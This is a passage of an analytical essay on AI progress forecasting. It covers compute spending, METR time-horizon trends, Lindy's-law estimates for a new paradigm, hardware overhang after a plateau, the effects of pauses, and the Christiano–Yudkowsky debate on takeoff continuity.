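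OpenAI has raised its spending plans since 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation. A higher total has a limited effect on the forecast because the model's results depend on how fast compute grows. If the increase raised research spending by 43% in every year, the horizon would gain less than half a doubling, or two to three months of progress. The slowdown would come later only if spending also kept growing for longer. These totals also include compute for serving customers, which the model leaves out.

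The plan may also prove too ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the plan depends on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March could run out in 2028. *OpenAI's compute infrastructure spending may reach $614 billion by 2030* (Yang, 2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein added up the company's disclosed contracts and reached a lower total. On that estimate, annual spending peaks at $184 billion in 2031. After that, compute could grow no faster than chips improve unless OpenAI signed new contracts.

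The horizon has also been growing faster than the seven-month trend. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. At that pace, AI would pass more milestones before a slowdown in 2028, which would shorten the delays. A system with a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026 would reach a one-month horizon in early 2028, before slower compute growth had much effect.

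The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes the recent acceleration as plausibly a one-time gain of less than a year on the long-term trend. If so, the old doubling time would return even without a slowdown in compute, and the four-month doubling time in the example would be too short.

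### How reliable the horizon is

The forecast also depends on a measure that is hard to extend to long tasks, though its growth rate seems less sensitive to measurement error than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the current pace and ten months if growth halves.

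Extending the time horizon by the same multiple may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth before 2025 came from that easy range, so the historical ratio may overstate how much a given increase in compute now lengthens the horizon.

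Ordinary work may be harder for AI systems than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's benchmark. He also finds that the length of research task they complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Starting from shorter tasks leaves more progress to make before transformative AI, so a slowdown in compute delays it longer.

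### Research labour

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the ideas equation and treat compute as the only effective input to algorithmic progress, arguing that experiments may be the bottleneck. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace on a fixed amount of hardware. Their forecast therefore holds only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

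An appendix adds human labour to the equation. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6x a year, and if that continued, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then take about 25 months instead of 27.

AI labour could grow much faster than human staff. Suppose compute growth fell from 3x a year to 1.7x, half the exponential rate. With the appendix's values, total research labour would have to grow about fivefold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. Hiring cannot increase labour that fast, but AI systems that do research might, if their work can replace people's.

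There is some evidence that AI assistance is already speeding up AI development. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. If this is right, progress can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, contrary to the simple model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't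 check the estimate properly.

### Waiting for a missing idea

In the model above, enough effective compute reaches any horizon, so the model cannot represent a method that lacks an essential idea. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long the wait for such an idea might be and argues that AGI may not be far away even if it needs a new paradigm.

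His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process of unknown duration will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the reasoning with a geyser. If a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour seems likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, another eruption within the hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

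Let *t* be the time since the last event. If the visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point between two eruptions, the share of the interval that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next eruption comes within a further time *x* if that share is greater than *t*/(*t* + *x*), and the probability of this is

*x* / (*t* + *x*)

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. With *t* = 9, the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding times are about five and sixteen years. He stresses the early end of the range because many people expect AGI from language models alone in about three to five years. But the formula also gives a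 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 27 years.

The result depends on what "about as long" means. Alexander treats the time already elapsed as the median of the remaining wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, defines the law by the mean. A distribution of the same kind with a mean remaining wait of nine years has a median of only 3.7 years, because a few very long waits pull the mean up. The rule of thumb doesn't settle which version is right.

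### Which event to count from

The choice of reference event makes an even larger difference. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to current models, and his formula gives a separate forecast for each:

| Landmark | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
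| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Long chains of reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

The wait for AGI should be short if it needs only another advance like reasoning models, and long if deep learning itself is the wrong approach. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He notes that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, also thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning. Their disagreement about how big the missing idea is matters more than the formula.

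The list contains too few intervals to test the rule well. In 1977, ten years after the first landmark in the table, the formula would have given a median wait of ten years and a 23% chance of waiting at least 33 years, which is how long the next landmark took. In 2014, it would have given a median of four years, and the transformer arrived in three. Both results are consistent with the formula, but its forecasts are so broad that few results would contradict them. Alexander also chose the landmarks knowing which ideas had led to language models, which someone in 1977 could not have known.

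The formula also starts with too high a chance of a breakthrough. One year after any event, it gives a 50% chance of another within the next year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) found the same fault in an almost identical rule, Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 years of failure to build AGI since 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it also implies a 50% chance in the first year, which Davidson considers far too high. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead, he gets 4% by 2036.

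Davidson's correction can considerably lengthen the estimated wait for a new paradigm. If the chance of another advance as important as the transformer was 10% in the first year after 2017, and nine years have passed without one, his method gives a 25% chance of one within the next six years and a 50% chance within 18. Both periods are twice as long as Alexander's. The 10% is an assumption, but any forecast of this kind needs such a number.

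### More researchers and harder ideas

Discoveries depend on research, so calendar time may be the wrong thing to count. Davidson's method can also count increases in total researcher-years or in the compute of the largest AI systems. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% by calendar years, 8% by researcher-years and 15% by compute. Both inputs were growing quickly, so a few years contained many more attempts than the same number of years had in the past.

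An invented example shows how much this could shorten the wait for a new paradigm. Suppose annual research effort has doubled every three years since 2017. If Alexander's formula is applied to total effort instead of years, the median wait is the time researchers need to do as much work again as they have done since the transformer. That takes 2.7 years if effort keeps doubling at the same rate, 3.8 years if it stays level, and about 15 if it falls by three-quarters. A plateau could itself cause such a fall, because investors and researchers may leave a field that has stopped producing gains. They might instead move from improving language models to looking for a replacement, which would shorten the wait.

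Later ideas may be harder to find. Alexander replies that growing fields add researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to the effort. He therefore expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and calls the law a useful upper bound on the wait. But this offsets the difficulty only while growth continues. In the ideas equation, algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute stops growing, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If new paradigms also require large experiments, a shortage of compute would slow progress on the present method and delay its replacement.

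### When the delay begins

Researchers are already looking for alternatives to language models, and if a replacement were ready before language models stalled, the plateau would cause no delay. If language models stall in 2029, Alexander's formula gives a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer will have arrived by then. If it hasn't, twelve years will have passed since the transformer, and the median further wait will be another twelve years. The forecast wait grows with each year that passes without such an advance, because the lack of one is evidence that such advances are rare.

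Developers still have to turn the discovery into a working system. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of that interval to scaling up. He expects a later paradigm to need less time, because laboratories already have the hardware to train models as large as the human brain. On that view, most of the delay for a paradigm found in 2030 would come from the search for the idea.

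## How unused computing power could speed up a late breakthrough

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined what would happen if hardware kept improving while software held AI back. They concluded that human-level AI would probably lead to gradual growth if it came early and to a sharp rise if it came late. The sharp rise depends on the hardware still being available when the breakthrough comes and on the new method being able to use it.

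### The argument, premise by premise

Shulman and Sandberg started from a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that cheap hardware would exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades. The forecast was that programmers would then probably develop the software within another two decades, so human-level AI would exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg adds a step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it at high speed.

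He found the hardware forecast plausible and the last step moderately plausible. Critics mostly objected to the step from hardware to software, since people can have fast computers without knowing how to write an AI. The evidence that he and Shulman reviewed was mixed. Better hardware had improved chess programs and computer vision, but better software often produced larger gains. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, with no comparable growth in machine intelligence.

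One explanation is that ideas are the bottleneck. Important ideas are rare, and researchers often have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so adding people helps little. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

What a project can do with the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware arrives last, human-level AI appears as soon as some project can afford to run it. That project is already using nearly all the compute it can get, so it can run few extra copies until hardware improves. If software arrives last, hardware has long been more than enough for human-level AI, so the project can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in its title for the second case, and notes that in the first case powerful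 AI would start out very expensive and therefore rare.

The last premise is that an AI's effective intelligence rises in proportion to the hardware it runs on. An intelligence explosion therefore begins at about the pace of Moore's law when hardware is the limit, whereas an AI held back by software gets years of accumulated hardware growth at once. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth.

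### A twenty-year wait

Suppose that in 2030 a project's whole budget buys just enough compute to run one human-level AI, and that compute per dollar doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project can run one copy that year, 32 in 2040 and 1,024 in 2050. If the software isn't ready until 2050, after ten doublings, the project can run 1,024 copies on the first day with the same budget. Both scenarios have the same number of copies in 2050, leaving aside whatever the AIs themselves contribute, but in the second the world has had no time to get used to the first few.

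A shorter plateau produces a much smaller overhang. On the same assumptions, a five-year wait allows about six copies and a ten-year wait allows 32. Chips have recently improved a little more slowly than assumed here. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.35x a year, a twenty-year wait would allow about 400 copies. A growing budget would raise all these numbers, and so would a method that needs less compute than today's. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need very little.

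Even a small surplus could be enough, depending on how much more compute the next stage of AI needs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the surplus as headroom at the moment when the software for AGI is ready:

headroom = compute that existing infrastructure can supply ÷ compute that AGI requires

The model assumes that the compute a system requires rises exponentially with its capability. In one illustration, headroom of 8 provides enough compute to reach superintelligence without a shortage. With headroom of 2, compute runs short somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, and the transition takes longer. With headroom of 0.75, the shortage begins before AGI and delays both AGI and superintelligence.

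For example, suppose superintelligence requires eight times as much compute as AGI. If compute doubles every two years, a developer with headroom of 2 has to wait four years for another fourfold increase. The five-year plateau above gives headroom of almost 6, which cuts the wait to about a year. A twenty-year plateau gives headroom of about 1,000, which eliminates the wait but is far more than the eightfold increase this step requires.

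### Training and running

The part of the argument about an early breakthrough fits current methods poorly. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that running the first human-level AI would take most of a project's compute, but training a language model takes far more compute than running it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* points out that the cluster that trained a model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends.

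A cluster that has trained a large model could then run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two, so the cluster could generate tokens roughly three times as fast as it trained on them. If it spent 8.6 months training on 400 trillion tokens, the number Nesov gives for a run he thought possible in 2026, it could then generate more than 50 million tokens a second. That is enough for about half a million copies, each writing 100 tokens a second. The real number would be lower because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

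The number of copies a training cluster can run also grows with the size of the training run. When developers use 100 times as much computing power for a run of the same duration, they typically make the model about ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data. The cluster is then 100 times larger and each copy needs ten times as much computing power, so the cluster can run about ten times as many copies.

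This weakens the claim that an early arrival is gradual, especially if it comes early because of heavy spending. The post on backfire risks assumes that takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through more money, better chips or better software. If they get there by spending more, they leave more software improvements undiscovered and can run more copies of the AI to find them. In the post's model, using up the available investment three times as fast before takeoff more than doubles the maximum speed of takeoff, but raises it by only a tenth without the extra copies. The post describes its numbers as illustrative and warns that the model could be wrong in important ways. One commenter objects that it treats the room for more spending as fixed, although growing chip production keeps adding to it. If so, waiting would also increase that room, and early spending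 would do more good than the model suggests.

Early AI could still be scarce if it needed a lot of compute for each answer. The same post describes a scenario in which developers in 2029 run ten AI researchers at a thousand times the normal cost, a year before they could have run 10,000. These first systems would be too few to speed up research much. Such scarcity is more likely if Ord is right that progress will depend increasingly on inference.

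### Which plateaus leave hardware behind

A plateau caused by a shortage of chips or electricity adds little spare hardware. In the other two kinds of plateau, where returns run out or an idea is missing, the amount of spare hardware depends on whether companies keep buying chips.

Companies have to keep buying chips because old ones wear out or become too inefficient to be worth their electricity. Until recently, most people in the industry expected chips to have a useful life of three to five years, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the computing power of the chips sold each year grew 2.5x annually before the plateau, every chip lasts five years, and computing power per dollar continues to improve 1.4x a year. The table shows the total computing power in use as a multiple of its level when the plateau began.

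| Annual spending on chips during the plateau | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its last level | 9 | 50 |
| Halves | 5 | 25 |
| Falls by 90% | 0.9 | 5 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |

Even constant spending produces a large overhang, increasing the stock of computing power fiftyfold in ten years, because each new generation of chips is better than the last. But if spending falls by 90%, the stock is smaller after five years than at the start, and there is no overhang to speed up progress after a breakthrough at that point. Even the stock's later recovery depends on chip designers continuing to improve their products for a much smaller market.

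Whether a plateau would cause such a collapse depends on how useful the existing systems are. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that companies may fail to earn back their investment even if the technology is valuable, because cheap open models limit what they can charge. A commenter replies that a crash would leave much of the hardware in place. In a good case, the commenter expects the largest models of about 2031 to use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as the models in use at the time of the comment. A crash might cut this to as little as a third. Survivors such as Google could take over the researchers and half-finished data centres of failed companies. One company with $40–80 billion of revenue could pay for 2–4 gigawatts of training compute and as much again for inference.

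That estimate is for a financial crash while models are still improving. A ten-year plateau would be a harder test, since companies would have to justify replacing their chips at least twice without better models to sell. They could justify this if businesses kept finding new uses for existing models.

### From surplus to shortage

The current wave of AI began with an overhang. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to designs for AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work took place on computers. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold from the beginning of 2022 to the second quarter of 2026.

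This increase was also 1,000-fold, as in the twenty-year example, but it took more than four years. Much of the surplus consisted of factories that could make AI chips, and companies still had to order the chips and build data centres for them. An overhang of production capacity therefore gives several years of fast growth rather than a sudden jump, which would need chips that are already installed.

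Demand for computing power now exceeds supply, even though capacity is doubling about every seven months. Software engineers often run many AI agents at once, and each can work for hours on a single request. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but have recently risen steeply. One analyst expects AI to take 69% of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2027. AI will probably use most advanced chip production by 2030, so a surplus like that of 2022 may not be available if a breakthrough comes in the 2030s.

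Chips already in use can still form an overhang, because their owners can change what they run. A laboratory with a much better method could quickly replace the old model on its own clusters. It would have to buy or rent any more chips, often from competitors or companies with long contracts. A laboratory with a tenth of the world's AI compute could increase its supply at most tenfold by taking over all the rest, and governments and competitors would probably stop it well before then.

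During a shortage, rents are high, so owners keep old chips running instead of scrapping them. Shortages also encourage manufacturers to expand, and if demand from existing services later levelled off, the new factories would add to the surplus.

### What the extra compute can do

If AI comes late because adding researchers doesn't speed up research much, as Shulman and Sandberg suggest, then adding a thousand AI researchers may not speed it up much either. The post on backfire risks assumes that 100 identical copies do ten times as much research as one. By the same square-root rule, 1,024 copies do only 32 times as much. The gain is smaller still if progress depends on experiments that take months.

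A developer could instead use the compute to run one copy of the AI faster, rather than running more copies. This would speed up reasoning that has to happen in sequence, which extra copies cannot do, but experiments would still take as long as before. How sharp a late takeoff is therefore depends partly on what held researchers up during the plateau. Fast AI could solve the next problem quickly if the delay came from thinking through a hard problem, but not if it came from waiting for long experiments.

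A new method might also run badly on old hardware. AI chips are especially good at multiplying large tables of numbers, the main calculation in today's neural networks. A paradigm that still used deep learning, as Alexander expects, could probably run on them, but one that needed a different kind of calculation might require new chips. Factories took time to adapt to AI designs after 2022, and Edelman and Ho estimate that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes two years. The overhang would then be in production capacity again, and growth would take years.

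Training could also be slow. Suppose the new system must learn from its experiences one after another, so training takes a year no matter how many chips are available. Its developer could then run thousands of copies, but an improved version would take another year to train unless the copies found a way to shorten the process. The amount of AI labour would increase suddenly, and its quality would then improve in yearly steps.

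### Whether a late arrival can be smooth

Tomasik expects a late and smooth takeoff, and these conditions leave more room for one than Sandberg allowed. It could happen if chip production stalled along with software progress, because there would then be little spare compute for a late system to use. It could also happen if the missing software came in many parts, because companies would use each part as researchers found it, and no single discovery would put all the spare compute to use.

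More compute can also partly replace better ideas. As calculation becomes cheaper, developers can afford larger searches and more trial and error. They may reach human level with a crude method that only just fits their budget, years before anyone finds an efficient one. The first such system would arrive late and still be expensive to run. Sandberg's own evidence lends this some support, since he notes that better hardware had helped researchers evolve new algorithms and use larger datasets. But an efficient method might follow soon afterwards, perhaps with the AI's help, and developers could then exploit the overhang.

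Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion is strongest if progress depends on a single missing idea that no affordable amount of compute can replace, and if people keep buying chips for other reasons in the meantime. In that case, the later the idea arrives, the faster AI capabilities will rise afterward.

Sandberg considered such a rise dangerous because societies would be unprepared and developers would have strong incentives to neglect safety to be first. He suggested creating institutions that could respond to an unexpected breakthrough, and perhaps slowing Moore's law. He doubted anyone would do either, because after years of disappointing results few would expect a breakthrough. Another option was to work towards brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, in the hope that it would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But a gap in neuroscience could delay emulation too, and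 it would then have its own overhang.

### Deliberate pauses

Governments or companies could also create a plateau on purpose by pausing the development of more capable AI while chip production continues. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that has automated software engineering and, at full speed, needs another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months whether or not it pauses, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

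If the laboratory pauses for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times as much compute. By Gan's equations, the takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, which is more than a third shorter. It ends at about month 23, five months later than it would have without the pause. Without the extra compute, a laboratory that paused would finish at month 30.

The effect of a pause on risk depends on when it starts. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger from each month that a system of a given capability is in use, from step hazard, the danger from each advance to a stronger system. In the scenario, full-speed development has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. If safety research achieves nothing during the pause, so that only the effect of compute is measured, a 12-month pause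 at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points. The world spends an extra year with the weakest system, which adds little danger, and less time with each of the stronger systems that follow. From month 12.8 onwards, the current system is dangerous enough that starting a pause raises the probability of catastrophe.

This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that advancing twice as fast for half as long carries the same risk. If the hazard rises more than proportionally, faster progress adds risk, an important exception that Gan takes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). In Gan's scenario, the early pause reduces cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.17. The laboratory then makes each advance between 1.35 and 2 times as fast as it would have without the pause. If step hazard rose with the square of speed,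 this faster catch-up would add at least 0.24 to cumulative hazard, and the pause would increase the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that if existing technology already carries some risk of catastrophe, stopping progress prolongs exposure to that risk, whereas further progress may bring solutions or make societies willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that some technological growth is typically safer than none. A long plateau might therefore be dangerous even if the takeoff after it were no faster.

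Gan notes that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that if an international agreement keeps compute idle, takeoff could be very fast when the agreement ends. Both warnings apply mainly to pauses that leave chip production running. If the laboratory's compute also stopped growing, the laboratory would resume at its old pace and still need 18 months. It would also lose the benefit of passing through the dangerous stages faster, so a pause without useful safety research would only add risk.

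A laboratory could use its extra compute for safety research instead of catching up. After a one-year pause in Gan's model, it needs only one-eighth of its compute, instead of half, to match its original pace, which leaves seven-eighths for safety. If it also spends the pause on safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. For this to work, safety research has to be at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Someone would also have to ensure that the laboratory didn't use the extra compute to go faster.

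An overhang can also make an agreement to pause harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that both stop advancing while their compute continues to grow. If the trailing country secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, but it would need only 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. The leading country therefore has less time to discover a violation and respond as the pause continues, so it needs more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the time available to respond shrinks for as long as compute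 keeps growing. Limits on chip production would slow this, but inspectors would then have to monitor chip factories as well as data centres.

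## Whether new technologies continue the old trend or break it

How sharply AI improves after a late breakthrough depends partly on how good the new method is when it first works. If it starts where language models stopped and improves at the same pace, the plateau only delays later progress. If it starts much higher or improves much faster, takeoff is sharper even without spare hardware. People cite the many past cases of new technologies replacing old ones in support of both outcomes.

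### Kurzweil's chain of computing technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for a smooth trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the speed of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, in instructions per second per $1,000 of inflation-adjusted cost. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but speed per dollar was growing exponentially long before they were invented.

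In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, but engineers move to another as the old one nears its limit, so computing power keeps growing exponentially. He explains this trend as feedback in which computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Computing power therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own level, which makes the growth exponential whichever technology supplies it.

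Kurzweil's data rise faster than that. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He attributes the acceleration to spending on computers, which was also growing exponentially. The chart therefore supports continuity in the sense that no technology started far above its predecessor, but it doesn't show a constant rate of improvement.

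Calculation per dollar grew exponentially for a century across five technologies, but that growth has since slowed. Kurzweil forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. At Nesov's price for a complete H100 system, $1,000 buys about 2.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, roughly a thousandth as much. Consumer hardware and lower precision would close part of that gap. Epoch AI estimates that calculation per dollar improves 1.35x a year, which implies a doubling time of 2.3 years, more than twice as long as the one Kurzweil reported in 2001.

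### Steps and waits

In 2005 the management researchers Sood and Tellis tested S-curves on 14 technologies in four markets. They found that progress was closer to a series of steps, with long flat periods followed by sharp improvements. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times and others never did, contrary to the usual belief that a new technology starts below the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

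A plateau in language models would therefore not prove that the method had reached its limit. Researchers might end the plateau by improving the same method, and language models could lose the lead to a rival method and later regain it.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned the staircase into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The model predicted performance better than traditional methods such as S-curves in a test on 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 technology-years of data. Every market had at least one technology that Moore's law failed to describe. The paper also points out that people quote the law in different versions. Doubling every year multiplies performance by about 1,000 in a decade, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 100. Unless the doubling time is stated, almost any exponential series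 can seem to confirm the law.

Technologies that had long average waits between improvements continued to improve in large steps. By analogy, a long plateau in AI might end with a large jump. But large jumps can still follow a steady long-run trend. A tenfold jump every ten years, for example, produces the same progress over the decade as steady growth of 26% a year.

Sood and colleagues also found that performance improved in smaller steps and after longer waits when more technologies competed. This fits the idea that competition divides a limited supply of money and researchers better than the idea that it spurs breakthroughs. If AI researchers reacted to a plateau by spreading out over many possible replacements, each replacement might advance slowly. The finding doesn't apply directly to competing companies that use the same technology, as the leading AI laboratories do now.

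### Resuming where the old method stopped

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the idea of succession to AI. He argues that laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while adding compute still improves language models. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try out proposals they already have. He then expects progress to resume at the same rate from the level where language models stopped. On this view, the best forecast extrapolates the current trend, even if language models never become AGI.

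The claim about the starting level has a plausible mechanism. Laboratories have no reason to adopt a method worse than their current one, and they would already have switched to one that was much better. So when the old method stalls, they adopt an alternative that is about as good. But this assumes they can tell how good the alternatives are without investing much in them. A method that shows its strength only in a very large training run could be far better than language models for years before anyone pays for such a run.

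Alexander gives less support for the claim about the rate. The rate depends on how fast compute grows and how much improvement each increase in compute brings. A new paradigm would benefit from the same growth in compute, but the improvement from each increase depends on the method. Kurzweil's doubling times also shortened as one computing technology replaced another.

A pause of a few months is likely only if a workable replacement already exists in some form. Alexander's rule of thumb gives a median wait of nine years for an undiscovered advance as important as the transformer. If progress stopped for nine years and then resumed from the same level at the same rate, AI would stay nine years behind its old trend. But laboratories might have a large stock of unused hardware by then, which could help the new method return AI to that trend quickly. Alexander's forecast is therefore more plausible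 for short stalls than for long ones.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a more general argument for continuity. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will probably build a slightly worse AGI first. That version would also be extremely valuable, so people would have a strong reason to build it. In Christiano's example, if an investor could fund an AI able to take over the world, someone could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that would only transform it, and collected six months of enormous profits.

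In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano applies this reasoning to new methods. He accepts that individual projects often make sudden gains, for example when someone learns a missing technical trick, but argues that the leading projects rarely do because they have already made the easy improvements. A new method that improves faster than the existing one could still produce a large jump, depending on when people start using it. Christiano bets that they will start while it is still slightly worse.

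An invented example shows why it matters when developers switch methods. Suppose language models score 100 on some test and gain 10 points a year, while a new method scores 80 and gains 30. After one year both score 110. If developers have been watching the new method and switch then, the score starts rising three times as fast, without a jump. If they notice the new method only two years later, it scores 170 and language models score 130. Switching then adds 40 points at once, or four years of progress at the old rate.

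Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of a system that broke the trend with few new ideas. Christiano put its lead at a few years of progress and attributed it to a large laboratory taking over from the individual programmers who had set the earlier records. He expects such leaps to become rare as investment grows, though he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a field that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

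This explanation makes Christiano's argument weaker for a new paradigm than for an established one. If Alexander is right that laboratories will neglect alternatives until language models stall, the replacement will come from a field with few researchers and many easy improvements left. Laboratories would then move billions of dollars into that field within months, transforming it as DeepMind's resources transformed computer Go. Christiano's case for continuity is stronger if several well-funded groups are already working on the new method when the plateau begins.

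Christiano also allows for one kind of hard takeoff. He thinks a sudden rise is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day become willing and able. The end of a long legal ban on automated AI research might have this effect.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that a worse version of a technology nearly always precedes the successful one. But he denies that the
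earlier version's effect is proportionate to its quality, because many technologies do almost nothing until they pass a threshold. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower. He knows of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so. Whether a reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. With a factor of 0.999, a reaction shrinks to about 0.005% of its initial size after 10,000 generations of neutrons. If the factor is just 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction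 grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could pass a similar threshold, with only a short time between a system that is mediocre at self-improvement and one that is very good at it.

He also compares humans with chimpanzees. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, he argues, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities, and that developers' intentions don't rule this out.

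The commercial growth of language models has so far been closer to what Christiano expected. For Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, he suggested that annual revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double each year. The industry has grown much faster; Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose ninefold during 2025. But this growth came from a series of improving products, not from a prototype that went from no value to enormous value. This record is evidence about progress within one paradigm, and only weak evidence about the first system built on a different one.

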